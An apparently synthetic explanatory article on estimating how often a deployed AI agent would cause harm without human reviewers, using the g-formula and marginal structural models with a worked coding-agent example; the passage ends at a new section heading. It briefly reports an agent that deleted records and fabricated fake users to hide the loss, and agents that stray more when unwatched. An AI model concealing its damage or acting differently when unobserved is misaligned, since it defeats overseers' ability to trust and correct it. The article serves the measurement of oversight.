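# Estimating how often a deployed AI agent causes harm when human reviewers keep intervening: the g-formula and marginal structural models

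## What an incident rate measures when reviewers can step in

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Companies that deploy agents often have people watching who can block a step or stop the work altogether. The natural measure of an agent's danger is its incident rate, the number of harmful events it causes divided by the amount of work it does. But reviewers step in more often when the agent's earlier behaviour looks bad, so the recorded rate reflects both what the agent does and what the reviewers prevent. Epidemiologists face the same problem when doctors change a patient's treatment because the patient is getting worse. James Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. The same line of work produced a second method, the marginal structural model. In principle,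 both can recover the incident rate the agent would have had with different reviewing or with none.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent lists the folders, deletes old log files, and proposes to delete a folder that holds the only copy of last year's invoices. A reviewer who reads each proposed command blocks this one and tells the agent to leave the folder alone. The agent frees up space elsewhere and finishes the task, and the company loses nothing. Does this count as an incident?

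Agents do sometimes get such commands through. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes a case where an agent deleted 1,206 executive records and then invented 4,000 fake users to hide the loss. That counts as an incident under any definition, but it is harder to decide whether the invoices do.

### What counts, and per what

Published definitions disagree on whether the blocked command is an incident. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, classifies an event that "could plausibly lead to" harm as only a hazard, and uses "incident" once an AI system has led to harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, write that a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm. They contrast both definitions with that of the AI Incident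 Database, a public collection of reports, which includes "near harm" as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, so the invoices folder case would be an incident under its definition.

Realised harm is a better basis for an incident rate than blocked commands. Nobody observed whether the blocked command would have done damage. Perhaps a backup existed, or the agent would have checked the folder before deleting it. Counting the block adds the reviewer's guess to the numerator, so the rate rises whenever reviewers get more nervous. An incident is therefore a harmful event that the agent caused, under a definition fixed before anyone examined the data.

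The blocked command stays in the record as an attempt. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats the chance of an out-of-scope effect at any step as the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt takes effect. A blocked attempt is evidence about both chances but does not count as an effect.

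An incident rate also needs a rule for counting repeated harms, such as whether an agent that deletes three folders within a minute has caused one incident or three. Sidhu and colleagues list this question as open. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts public reports into incidents, takes its rule from the AI Incident Database. Under that rule, a single harmful event or an unbroken period of harm counts as one incident, which includes any later lawsuits or fines.

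An incident rate also needs a denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records, but they don't give a rate because a registry of disclosures doesn't count uneventful work. A company with full logs can divide by tasks, sessions or actions. Three incidents in 1,000 tasks of 40 actions each make a rate of 3 per 1,000 tasks, or 0.075 per 1,000 actions. But reviewers can change the number of actions. If a reviewer stops a task at action 10, the other 30 drop out of the denominator, along with any harm they would have caused. The number of tasks started is a safer denominator because nobody has intervened in a task before it begins. If each task scores 1 when it contains at least one incident and 0 otherwise, the incident rate is the probability that a task contains an incident.

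The analysis also needs to separate reviewers' looks from their interventions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring from intervening, and its category of intervening includes everything from correcting an output to retraining the system. A rate per task needs a narrower definition. A look is a reviewer reading what the agent has done or proposes, without changing it. An intervention is an act that changes what the agent does next in that task, such as blocking, correcting or stopping it. Retraining the model next month doesn't count, because it affects other tasks. In the invoices case, the reviewer looked at every command and intervened once. Bouke makes much the same distinction for monitors, since a monitor that stops a run changes how runs end, while one that only observes can affect only the record.

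*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before an intervention, so a long task may well contain several interventions.

### Three rates for one agent

A review rule states when reviewers intervene, given the task's history. The history is everything recorded about the task up to that moment, including earlier interventions. "Block any deletion outside the temporary folder" and "never intervene" are both review rules. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, makes expected loss depend on such a policy, which specifies how detection works, what response follows, who has the authority, and how long it all takes. An agent's incident rate is therefore defined only for a given review rule.

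The as-reviewed rate is the incident rate under the review that actually took place. It is the right number to give a regulator, an insurer or customers when reporting harm that occurred. For example, the AI Act's reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days according to the kind of harm, and they don't depend on how much worse things might have been.

A company that wants to run its agent without reviewers needs to know the never-intervene rate, which is the incident rate that would have occurred had no reviewer intervened. A low as-reviewed rate is poor evidence that the never-intervene rate is also low, because excellent reviewers can keep incidents rare even when the agent is dangerous.

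Many real decisions are about review rules that fall between the current one and never intervening. For example, reviewers might intervene only on commands that delete or overwrite something, or wait for a second warning sign before stepping in. Each rule has its own incident rate, which neither the as-reviewed rate nor the never-intervene rate measures.

The as-reviewed rate can be far below the never-intervene rate. Waymo, which runs robot taxis, has published figures close to both rates for the same driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The cars had 17 contacts in those miles (an eighteenth happened in a car with no operator). Waymo also simulated what would have happened in the few seconds after each operator takeover if the operator had not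 taken over, and found 29 further contacts. That makes about 2.8 contacts per million miles as reviewed and about 7.5 if nobody had intervened, assuming the 17 would have happened anyway. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, so counting each takeover as an averted collision would have greatly overestimated the number averted. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", even though each covered only a few seconds, whereas an AI agent may go on working for an hour after a reviewer blocks a deletion.

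Without simulation or further assumptions, the record gives only a range for the share of runs that would have ended in harm without intervention. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, considers *n* runs, of which *k* end in known harm and *m* end unresolved after an intervention, and puts the share between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *m*)/*n*. With 500 runs, no known harm and 12 unresolved, the range is 0 to 2.4%, before allowing for sampling error. The range is narrow enough to be useful when interventions are rare, but if reviewers cut short 30% of tasks, it is 30 percentage points wide and of little use.

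### Why the untouched tasks mislead

A tempting way to narrow the range is to learn from the tasks in which nobody intervened. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a fairly careful version of this. Its tool, Governor, steers agents while they run. For each intervention, it looks up the past success rate of tasks with the same current features and no intervention.

Because of confounding, the incident rate among tasks that reviewers left alone is lower than the rate we would see if they never intervened. Suppose an agent hits a permission error and retries with wider permissions. This warning sign makes a reviewer more likely to step in, and it also makes harm more likely if nobody does. The tasks that reviewers leave alone are therefore mostly those with less risk of harm. Tasks with interventions may even show more incidents than tasks without, which could wrongly suggest that reviewers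 cause harm. When there is only one moment at which to intervene, the simple, long-established correction is to compare tasks that share the same warning sign, then average the results in proportion to how often each sign occurs among all tasks.

The remedy fails when a task has several such moments, and a causal diagram makes it easier to see why. Suppose a reviewer may step in at two moments during a task. L₁ is the set of warning signs on record just before the first moment, and A₁ is the reviewer's choice there, 1 for an intervention and 0 for none. L₂ and A₂ are the same for the second moment. Y is 1 if the task contains an incident and 0 otherwise. U is anything that affects the agent's behavior but isn't logged, such as a misreading of the request. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects.

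In the diagram, L₁, A₁, L₂, A₂ and Y occur in that order. Arrows go from the warning signs to the reviewer's later choices and to Y, because the signs prompt intervention and predict harm. Arrows also go from both choices to Y, because interventions can prevent harm, and from A₁ to A₂, because a reviewer who has stepped in once may watch more closely. The troublesome arrow goes from A₁ to L₂, because an early correction changes what the agent does and therefore whether it shows a warning sign later. U has arrows to L₁, L₂ and Y but none to A₁ or A₂, because we assume reviewers react only to what is on record.

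L₂ is a time-varying confounder, a changing feature of the task that affects both later intervention and harm, and here an earlier intervention has altered it. An analyst who ignores L₂ compares calm tasks with troubled ones at the later moment, but holding L₂ fixed leaves out any benefit the early correction had by removing the warning sign.

Holding the warning sign fixed also introduces a subtler bias. Consider the tasks that show no warning sign at the later moment. If nobody had stepped in earlier, the missing sign suggests that the agent understood the request. If a reviewer had corrected the agent, the correction may only have removed the visible symptoms of a misreading that is still there. Among tasks with no warning sign, the corrected ones therefore contain more hidden misreadings, which makes the correction look worse than it was. Ordinary regression is biased whether or not it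 includes the warning sign, as the arithmetic for a coding task with two reviews shows. Governor's matching has a related weakness, because the features it matches on are partly the product of earlier interventions and their mix would have been different without interventions.

### Three assumptions

Statisticians define the target using potential outcomes. Y(a₁, a₂) is the outcome a task would have if the reviewer chose a₁ at the earlier moment and a₂ at the later one. Each task has four potential outcomes, Y(0, 0), Y(1, 0), Y(0, 1) and Y(1, 1), but the log contains only one. The as-reviewed rate is P(Y = 1), and the never-intervene rate is P(Y(0, 0) = 1). For any other review rule g, which maps the history to a choice, the rate is P(Y(g) = 1). *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar setup for AI agents, but lets the number of moments vary because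 an intervention can change how many tool calls the agent makes afterward.

Getting from the logs to P(Y(0, 0) = 1) takes assumptions, and the one most likely to worry a sceptic is exchangeability: given the recorded history, the choice to intervene carries no further information about the harm that would follow. In symbols,

Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₁ | L₁, and Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₂ | L₁, A₁ = a₁, L₂,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". (For a rule that responds to later warning signs, the same must hold of the signs that would follow.) The missing arrows from U to the reviewer's choices are what make this true in the diagram. It fails if the reviewer blocked the invoices command because a colleague had mentioned at lunch that the backups were broken. Sawarni and colleagues get exchangeability by design, because they assigned interventions at random. With ordinary deployment logs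 nobody can test it. Analysts can ask how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain their result away, which is what a statistic called the E-value measures, and *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends it to treatments that change over time.

Positivity requires that, at each relevant history, reviewers sometimes made the choice that the review rule of interest calls for. For the never-intervene rule that means

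P(A₁ = 0 | L₁) > 0, and P(A₂ = 0 | L₁, A₁ = 0, L₂) > 0,

at every history that can arise when nobody intervenes. This tends to fail in the worst possible place. If reviewers block every command that would delete a production database, no log contains a run in which such a command went through, and no reweighting will produce one. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, a framework for judging changes to a deployed agent from its existing logs, point out a lopsidedness here. Logs from a permissive system can settle what a stricter one would have stopped, provided somebody declares what a stop costs, whereas logs from a strict system leave open what a looser one would have let happen. Never intervening is the loosest rule there is.

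Consistency is the assumption that a task's observed outcome is the one it would have under the interventions it received: if A₁ = a₁ and A₂ = a₂, then Y = Y(a₁, a₂). This requires "no intervention" to mean the same thing in the logs as in the deployment the company is planning for. But somebody was usually watching when the logs were recorded, and an agent that can tell it is being watched may behave differently. When Zhao and colleagues announced an automatic gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than predicted from the logs of runs without the announcement. Sawarni and colleagues also require that an intervention in one task not affect another, which would fail if a reviewer's correction went into a memory that later tasks share.

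### What the methods do, and who has used them

The g-formula averages the risk of harm over the histories that could arise under the chosen review rule, weighting each history by its probability under that rule. A marginal structural model gives average harm as a function of the sequence of interventions. Analysts usually fit it with inverse probability weighting, which weights each task by one divided by the probability of the interventions it received, given its history.

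UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* explains that the g-formula needs correct models of how the warning signs and the harm arise, while the weights need a correct model of how the interventions come about. A company that trains its reviewers on a written policy may know more about them than about its agent, which would favour the weights. But if the reviewers follow the policy exactly, positivity fails. Lu, Picciotto and colleagues describe a partial check for the g-formula, which is to simulate what happened without changing anything and compare the result with the recorded outcomes.

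As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an analysis of human review of a deployed agent that uses the g-formula or a marginal structural model. Zhao and colleagues come closest, deriving part of their method from the g-formula and testing it on agents in simulated settings. But their gates are automatic, and every log comes from a system that let all calls through, so there were no reviewers' decisions to correct for. Sawarni and colleagues randomised reviews on benchmarks and used a method related to these two. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) uses another epidemiological design, the cohort study, but treats the agents' own behaviour as the exposure.

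Missing records may be part of the reason. Bouke reviewed 102 published safety evaluations of agents, and none reported everything needed to estimate how runs end, attempt by attempt. Companies' private logs may be better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, lists what a usable record of human takeovers would include: what triggered the takeover, which action the machine proposed and which it executed, how the run ended, and which stretches were autonomous, human-controlled or resumed. A run still counts as assisted if a person rescued it halfway and the machine then finished alone.

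## A worked example: a coding agent reviewed twice in each task

We chose every number in this example's data set, so we can calculate the true never-intervene rate and check which methods estimate it correctly.

A company runs a coding agent on 20,000 tasks, each a bug to fix in a shared code base. A reviewer looks at every task twice. The reviewer first looks after the agent has written a plan, and a coin flip determines whether the reviewer intervenes by correcting it. The agent then starts work, and in some tasks it tries to edit files outside its assigned folder, which is the warning sign. At the second look, the reviewer may intervene by undoing the agent's edits and restating the request. An incident is a fault that the agent's change causes in the live product within a week.

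In the earlier notation, A₁ is the coin flip, L₂ is the warning sign, A₂ is the choice at the second look and Y is the incident. There is no L₁, because the coin flip doesn't depend on anything about the task.

The warning appears in 40% of tasks without an intervention at the first review and in 20% of tasks with one. Reviewers intervene at the second review in 80% of tasks with a warning and 10% of tasks without one, which we call calm tasks. Only the warning affects that decision. Incidents occur in 20% of warned tasks without an intervention at the second review, 5% of warned tasks with one, and 1% of calm tasks with or without one. The counts below leave out random variation, so they match these percentages exactly.

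| First intervention | Warning | Second intervention | Tasks | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5,400 | 54 | 1% |
| No | No | Yes | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| No | Yes | No | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3,200 | 160 | 5% |
| Yes | No | No | 7,200 | 72 | 1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
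| **All tasks** | | | **20,000** | **620** | **3.1%** |

The as-reviewed rate is 3.1%. What would it have been if the reviewers had never intervened?

### Sorting tasks by the interventions they received

The quickest answer comes from the tasks that reviewers left alone both times. Of these 6,200 tasks (5,400 calm and 800 warned), 214 ended in an incident, a rate of 3.45%. Reviewers intervened both times in another 2,400 tasks, and 88 of those ended in an incident, a rate of 3.67%. On these figures, two interventions are slightly worse than none. In a real log of this size, the gap of 0.2 percentage points could be due to chance, but a manager who assumed so would still conclude that the reviewers achieve nothing.

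This is the confounding described earlier. Only 13% of the tasks with no interventions had a warning, compared with 67% of the tasks with two. Tasks with only a second intervention had the highest observed harm rate, 4.37%, because 84% of them had a warning.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a similar example, an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV who could be treated at two times. Doctors give the second treatment more often to patients whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, has fallen. People treated twice end up 13.3 points lower on a health score than people never treated, even though the treatment has no effect.

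### Comparing tasks with the same warning

The obvious fix is to compare tasks with the same warning status and the same second-intervention status. Among warned tasks with no second intervention, the incident rate is 20% whether or not the reviewer corrected the plan earlier. Among warned tasks with a second intervention it is 5% either way, and among calm tasks it is always 1%, so the first intervention now appears to have no effect.

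A coin flip decided which tasks got the first intervention, a correction to the plan, so the tasks with and without it don't differ systematically in any other way. The 10,000 tasks without it had 380 incidents, and the 10,000 with it had 240. Correcting the plan therefore prevented about 140 incidents, even with reviewers stepping in again later.

The comparison leaves out those 140 incidents because it holds the warning fixed, and the first intervention works entirely by preventing warnings. It measures only what *Causal Inference* describes as the direct effect, the part of the first intervention's effect that doesn't pass through the warning. In this data set the direct effect is zero.

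Regression has the same problem when it includes the warning, since it then compares tasks that share a warning status. If the model includes the warning, the second intervention and their interaction, the coefficient on the first intervention is exactly zero. A regression without the warning can do no better than the 3.45% and 3.67% above.

An analyst might still hope to get the never-intervene rate by averaging over warned and calm tasks. In the whole log, 30% of tasks had a warning. Weighting the untouched tasks accordingly gives

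0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

This estimate is closer to the truth than 3.45% but still too low, because half the tasks in the log had a first intervention that made a warning less likely. If nobody intervened, 40% of tasks would have a warning.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) shows how misleading such an average can be. It uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people for whom every potential outcome is known, including those a real study could never observe. The true risk is 66% with no exposure and 48% with exposure at both moments. Averaging over the overall frequency of the warning variable gives 59% in both cases, which would hide the 18-point benefit.

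### The g-formula by hand

To repair the average, we only need to change the weights. For the never-intervene rate, the right frequency of warnings is the one among tasks that had no first intervention. That gives

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 0.6% + 8.0% = 8.6%.

With two reviews, the g-formula works forward through the task's history. If reviewers don't intervene at the first review, 60% of tasks stay calm and 40% show a warning. If they don't intervene at the second review either, 1% of the calm tasks and 20% of those with a warning end in an incident.

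The three assumptions from the previous section justify the calculation, one step at a time. The aim is the never-intervene rate, P(Y(0, 0) = 1). Because a coin flip decides the first intervention, the tasks without one are a fair sample of all tasks:

P(Y(0, 0) = 1) = P(Y(0, 0) = 1 | A₁ = 0).

The next step splits these tasks by whether a warning appeared, which is ordinary probability and needs no assumption:

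= Σ P(L₂ = l | A₁ = 0) × P(Y(0, 0) = 1 | A₁ = 0, L₂ = l),

where the sum runs over l = 0 (calm) and l = 1 (warned). Exchangeability at the second look then makes the tasks that reviewers left alone a fair sample of all tasks with the same history, so we can add the condition A₂ = 0. Positivity guarantees that such tasks exist. Finally, consistency lets us replace the potential outcome Y(0, 0) with the recorded outcome Y, since these tasks in fact had no intervention:

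= Σ P(L₂ = l | A₁ = 0) × P(Y = 1 | A₁ = 0, L₂ = l, A₂ = 0).

Everything in the last line is in the table of counts. The same steps give the incident rate for the other three sequences of interventions:

- **First only:** 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.
- **Second only:** 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.
- **Both:** 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

The table below sets these beside the two earlier attempts.

| Interventions | Sorting by interventions received | Averaging over all warnings in the log | g-formula |
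|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| First only | 2.0% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Second only | 4.37% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Both | 3.67% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

So without the reviewers, the agent would have caused about 1,720 incidents in the 20,000 tasks, nearly three times the 620 recorded. If the reviewers had intervened twice in every task, it would have caused 360.

We can check the arithmetic by putting the reviewers' actual behaviour into the g-formula, which should return the as-reviewed rate. Without a first intervention, warned tasks have an incident rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%. With a first intervention, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%. The average of the two overall rates is 3.1%, which matches the recorded rate.

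### The same answer by weighting

Inverse probability weighting gives 8.6% without using the frequency of warnings. It reweights the 6,200 tasks with no intervention, the same group that gave the misleading 3.45%, to correct the group's makeup.

A task that develops a warning has a 0.5 chance of passing the first review without intervention, and then a 0.2 chance of passing the second. The chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so each of the 800 tasks with a warning and no intervention gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. For a task without a warning, the chances are 0.5 and 0.9, so the weight is 1/0.45 = 2.22. Tasks with a warning get more weight because reviewers rarely let them through without intervening.

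| Untouched tasks | Number | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5,400 | 2.22 | 12,000 | 120 |
| Warned | 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | 6,200 | | 20,000 | 1,720 |

The weighted incident rate is 1,720 / 20,000 = 8.6%. The weighted tasks form what epidemiologists call a pseudo-population, an imaginary set of 20,000 tasks in which nobody intervened. In it, 40% of tasks have a warning, which is the correct share.

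The agreement with the g-formula is an algebraic necessity. Call the total number of tasks *n*. The number of tasks in any row of the log is

*n* × P(a₁) × P(l | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, l).

Each task's weight is one divided by P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, l). The number of tasks with the history a₁, l, a₂ is *n* × P(a₁) × P(l | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, l). Multiplying this number by the weight cancels the reviewers' probabilities and leaves *n* × P(l | a₁), where P(l | a₁) is the frequency of warnings that the g-formula uses.

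The second method therefore does not independently confirm the first. *Causal Inference* points out that when an analyst computes both from the same complete table, they give the same number even if the assumptions are false and the number has no causal meaning.

Comparing the two estimates is informative only when the record is too detailed to tabulate and analysts need statistical models to fill the gaps, as in studies of autoworkers at General Motors and of HIV patients on the drug zidovudine. At least one of the models is wrong if the estimates differ by more than chance allows, but both could still be wrong in the same direction if they agree.

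### The marginal structural model

We now have four incident rates, one for each sequence of interventions. A marginal structural model writes them as a single equation. In percentage points,

P(Y(a₁, a₂) = 1) = 8.6 − 3.8a₁ − 6.0a₂ + 3.0a₁a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for an intervention and 0 for none. The model is marginal because it averages over warned and calm tasks, and structural because it describes potential outcomes instead of recorded ones.

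Correcting the plan lowers the incident rate by 3.8 points if the reviewer doesn't intervene again. Intervening only at the second review lowers it by 6.0 points. Doing both lowers it by 6.8 points, less than the sum of 9.8, because the two interventions partly prevent the same incidents. The interaction term of +3.0 accounts for the difference.

This equation has four coefficients for four incident rates, so it assumes nothing and saves nothing. The savings come with longer tasks. Ten moments of review allow 1,024 sequences of interventions, and no company has enough incidents to estimate a separate rate for each. A common shortcut is to let the incident rate depend only on the number of interventions. Fitted to our weighted data, such a model gives

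7.85 − 3.4 × (number of interventions).

A model that assumes every intervention lowers the harm rate by the same amount needs only two coefficients. But it estimates the harm rate at 7.85% with no interventions, when the true rate is 8.6%, and at 1.05% with both, when the true rate is 1.8%. The weights are exactly correct here, so the error comes from that assumption.

Shinozaki and Suzuki therefore stress the distinction between the marginal structural model and the weighting that analysts use to fit it. The marginal structural model describes how harm depends on interventions, while the weights come from a model of the reviewers. Either model can be wrong while the other is right, and better weights cannot correct a marginal structural model that has the wrong functional form. As we saw, weighting can also estimate the never-intervene rate without a marginal structural model.

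### Rules that respond to the warning

No company would make a second intervention in every calm task. A more realistic review rule is never to correct the plan, and to intervene at the second look only if there is a warning. The g-formula handles this easily, by applying to each history the choice that the rule calls for:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

Weighting gives the same result from the tasks that happened to follow the rule. There are 5,400 calm tasks with no interventions, which stand for 12,000, and 3,200 warned tasks with only a second intervention, which stand for 8,000 at a weight of 2.5. Together they have 520 weighted incidents in 20,000 tasks. (*Causal Inference* cautions that stabilised weights, a popular variant, do not work for rules that respond to what happens during a task.)

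This equals the incident rate when reviewers always make the second intervention, since intervening in calm tasks makes no difference in this data set. But the rule takes 8,000 interventions instead of 20,000. Compared with never intervening, it prevents 1,200 incidents, or one for about every seven interventions. Correcting every plan as well would lower the incident rate to 1.8%. It would add 20,000 interventions at the first look and save 4,000 at the second, or 100 extra interventions for each further incident prevented. The marginal structural model above isn't enough to evaluate such rules, because its equation covers only sequences fixed in advance.

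A company might also want to know what happens if its reviewers intervene slightly less often. Suppose the odds of a second intervention fall by half, perhaps because each reviewer has more agents to watch. In warned tasks the odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1, so reviewers step in two-thirds of the time and the incident rate in those tasks is 10%. If the coin flip still decides the first intervention, the overall incident rate rises from 3.1% to 3.7%. Statisticians call the result of such a shift an incremental effect. Estimating it requires less from the data than estimating the never-intervene rate, because it never relies on a choice that reviewers did not make.

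### When an unrecorded cause produces both the warning and the harm

In the data so far, comparing tasks with the same warning made a useful intervention look useless, and this comparison can mislead even more. Suppose now that correcting the plan prevents no harm. In 40% of tasks the agent has misread the request, and nobody records this. If reviewers leave the task alone at the second look, 20% of misread tasks and 1% of other tasks end in an incident. Without a correction, every misreading leads to stray edits and so to a warning. A correction stops the stray edits in half of the misread tasks, but the agent still misunderstands the request.

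Among the 10,000 tasks without a correction, the 6,000 calm ones contain no misreadings, so their incident rate when left alone is 1%. Among the 10,000 with a correction, 8,000 are calm, and 2,000 of those hide a misreading. Their incident rate is

(2,000 × 20% + 6,000 × 1%) / 8,000 = 5.75%.

Correcting the plan changes no outcome, but an analyst who compares corrected and uncorrected calm tasks would conclude that it makes incidents nearly six times as likely. The calm, corrected tasks have more incidents because they include the hidden misreadings. The warned tasks don't offset this error, since their rate is 20% with or without a correction. Averaging the calm and warned rates by their shares of the log gives 6.7% without a correction and 10.0% with one.

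The g-formula correctly gives the same harm rate with and without a correction. Without one, the rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%, and with one it is 0.8 × 5.75% + 0.2 × 20% = 8.6%. The correction increases the calm group's share of tasks from 60% to 80% but also raises the harm rate in that group from 1% to 5.75%, and the two changes cancel.

Nobody had to measure the misreadings, because the reviewers' choices still depended only on the coin flip and the recorded warning. *Causal Inference* shows the same thing in its HIV trial, where an unmeasured difference in patients' immune systems affects both their CD4 counts and their health. Comparing patients with the same CD4 count, whether high or low, makes the useless treatment look harmful by 8 points, but the g-formula correctly estimates an effect of zero.

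The error can be in either direction. *An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) uses an invented study of a million people in which treatment at both time points raises the CD4 count by 50.0. The plain comparison gives 60.9, and a regression that includes the earlier measurement of the virus gives 42.6. An analyst who didn't know the true effect would have no reason to prefer either estimate.

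### If reviewers intervene in every warned task

Suppose the original data change in only one way: the company tells its reviewers to step in at the second look whenever there is a warning, and they always do. The agent is the same, so the true never-intervene rate is still 8.6%. The as-reviewed rate falls to 2.2%. But the log no longer contains any warned tasks that reviewers left alone, so positivity fails.

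The g-formula now has a gap in it:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × (unknown).

The unknown incident rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the never-intervene rate lies between 0.6% and 40.6%. More tasks under the same policy would not narrow this 40-point range.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use the same reasoning for treatments given at a single time. They estimate the effect where people with similar records received different treatments. For everyone else, they assume the best and worst possible outcomes, so the range is wider when more people lack such a comparison. If our reviewers had intervened on every attempt to delete a production database and on nothing else, and such attempts arose in 0.5% of tasks when nobody intervened earlier, the range for the never-intervene rate would be half a percentage point wide.

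Statistical software may hide the problem. A program that weights the untouched tasks will use only the 5,400 calm ones and, if it divides by the sum of the weights, will report an incident rate of 1.0%. The problem is visible in the sum of the weights, which is 12,000 when it should be 20,000. A regression may fill the gap with the assumption that a second intervention has the same effect in warned tasks as in calm ones. Since it has no effect in calm tasks, the model would predict a 5% incident rate for warned tasks left alone, and the g-formula would return 2.6%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls relying on untenable assumptions in this way "wishful extrapolation" and argues that researchers should report the range.

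Even when positivity holds, the estimate can be imprecise if very few warned tasks go without intervention. In the original data, 800 warned tasks had no intervention, and the estimate of 8.6% had a sampling error of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. If reviewers intervened 99% of the time, there would be only 40 such tasks, each with a weight of 200. The estimate would then depend mostly on about eight incidents, and the error would grow to about plus or minus 5 points.

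### If "no intervention" means something else in the log

Consistency can fail in a way that the counts don't reveal. A reviewer watched the coding agent on all 20,000 tasks, including those where the reviewer did nothing. Suppose the agent strays from its folder more often when it can tell that nobody is watching, so that warnings appear in 50% of tasks instead of 40%. The incident rate without reviewers would then be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. The 8.6% figure would still be the correct incident rate for reviewers who kept watching but never intervened.

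### If reviewers act on something they don't record

The last change is the hardest to detect. Every count in the original table stays the same, but the reviewers now intervene a second time on the warned tasks that look most dangerous, judging by signs that are not in the log. Without the second intervention, those tasks would have had a 40% incident rate, compared with the recorded 20% for the warned tasks they leave alone.

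In the half of the log without a first intervention, reviewers chose 80% of the warned tasks. The true incident rate for warned tasks, had nobody stepped in, is therefore

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%,

and the true never-intervene rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 36% = 15.0%. Both methods still give 8.6%, since both assume that the warned tasks reviewers left alone are typical of all warned tasks.

The reviewers need only modest skill at spotting danger for the estimate to miss more than 40% of the incidents that would occur. Of the 4,000 warned tasks in that half, 1,440 were heading for an incident. The reviewers stepped into 1,280 of those, or 89%, and into 75% of the rest. A company would surely hope for more skill than that from its reviewers.

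The error can also run the other way. Reviewers may react to edits that look alarming and miss the quiet ones. If the tasks they chose would have had only a 5% incident rate anyway, the second intervention achieves nothing and the true never-intervene rate is 3.8%. More generally, if *h* is the percentage of chosen tasks that would have ended in an incident, and calm tasks raise no such problem, the never-intervene rate in percent is

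2.2 + 0.32*h*.

The methods in effect assume that *h* is 20. Each 10 points by which *h* is really higher add 3.2 points to the answer.

Recalculating a result under a range of such assumptions is called sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) extends the approach to treatments that change over time, where an unrecorded reason could affect treatment at any step. Other methods assume a limit on how far an unrecorded cause can shift the odds of treatment. In our example, the odds of a second intervention are 8 to 1 for warned tasks heading for an incident and 3 to 1 for other warned tasks, a ratio of about 2.7. An analyst who believed the ratio couldn't exceed 1.5 could rule out the figure of 15.0%. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) derives limits of this kind for small shifts in the odds of treatment, but leaves a practical method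 for estimating them over several points in time to future work.

An analyst cannot determine from these calculations whether there was an unrecorded reason for a reviewer's decision. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* acknowledges the same limit in its own data.

A company could ask reviewers to log their reasons, but this would only partly help. Suppose they mark each warned task "dangerous" or "probably fine" before deciding, and always step in when they have written "dangerous". The log then contains the reason for every choice, which restores exchangeability. But positivity now fails because no task marked "dangerous" was ever left alone. As a result, *h* could be anything from 0 to 100, and the never-intervene rate could be anywhere between 2.2% and 34.2%. To narrow that range, the reviewers would sometimes have to leave a task alone after marking it "dangerous", perhaps in a copy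 of the system where a fault harms nobody.

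## Autoworkers at General Motors: simulating long histories with the g-formula

The coding agent had two reviews and one warning sign, so a table of eight rows held every history in its log. Real agents may take hundreds of steps, and no log is large enough to include every path they could follow. Epidemiologists who study factory workers have the same problem, because workers' exposure and health change over decades. They fill the gaps in their data with statistical models and simulation.

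### Sick workers leave their jobs

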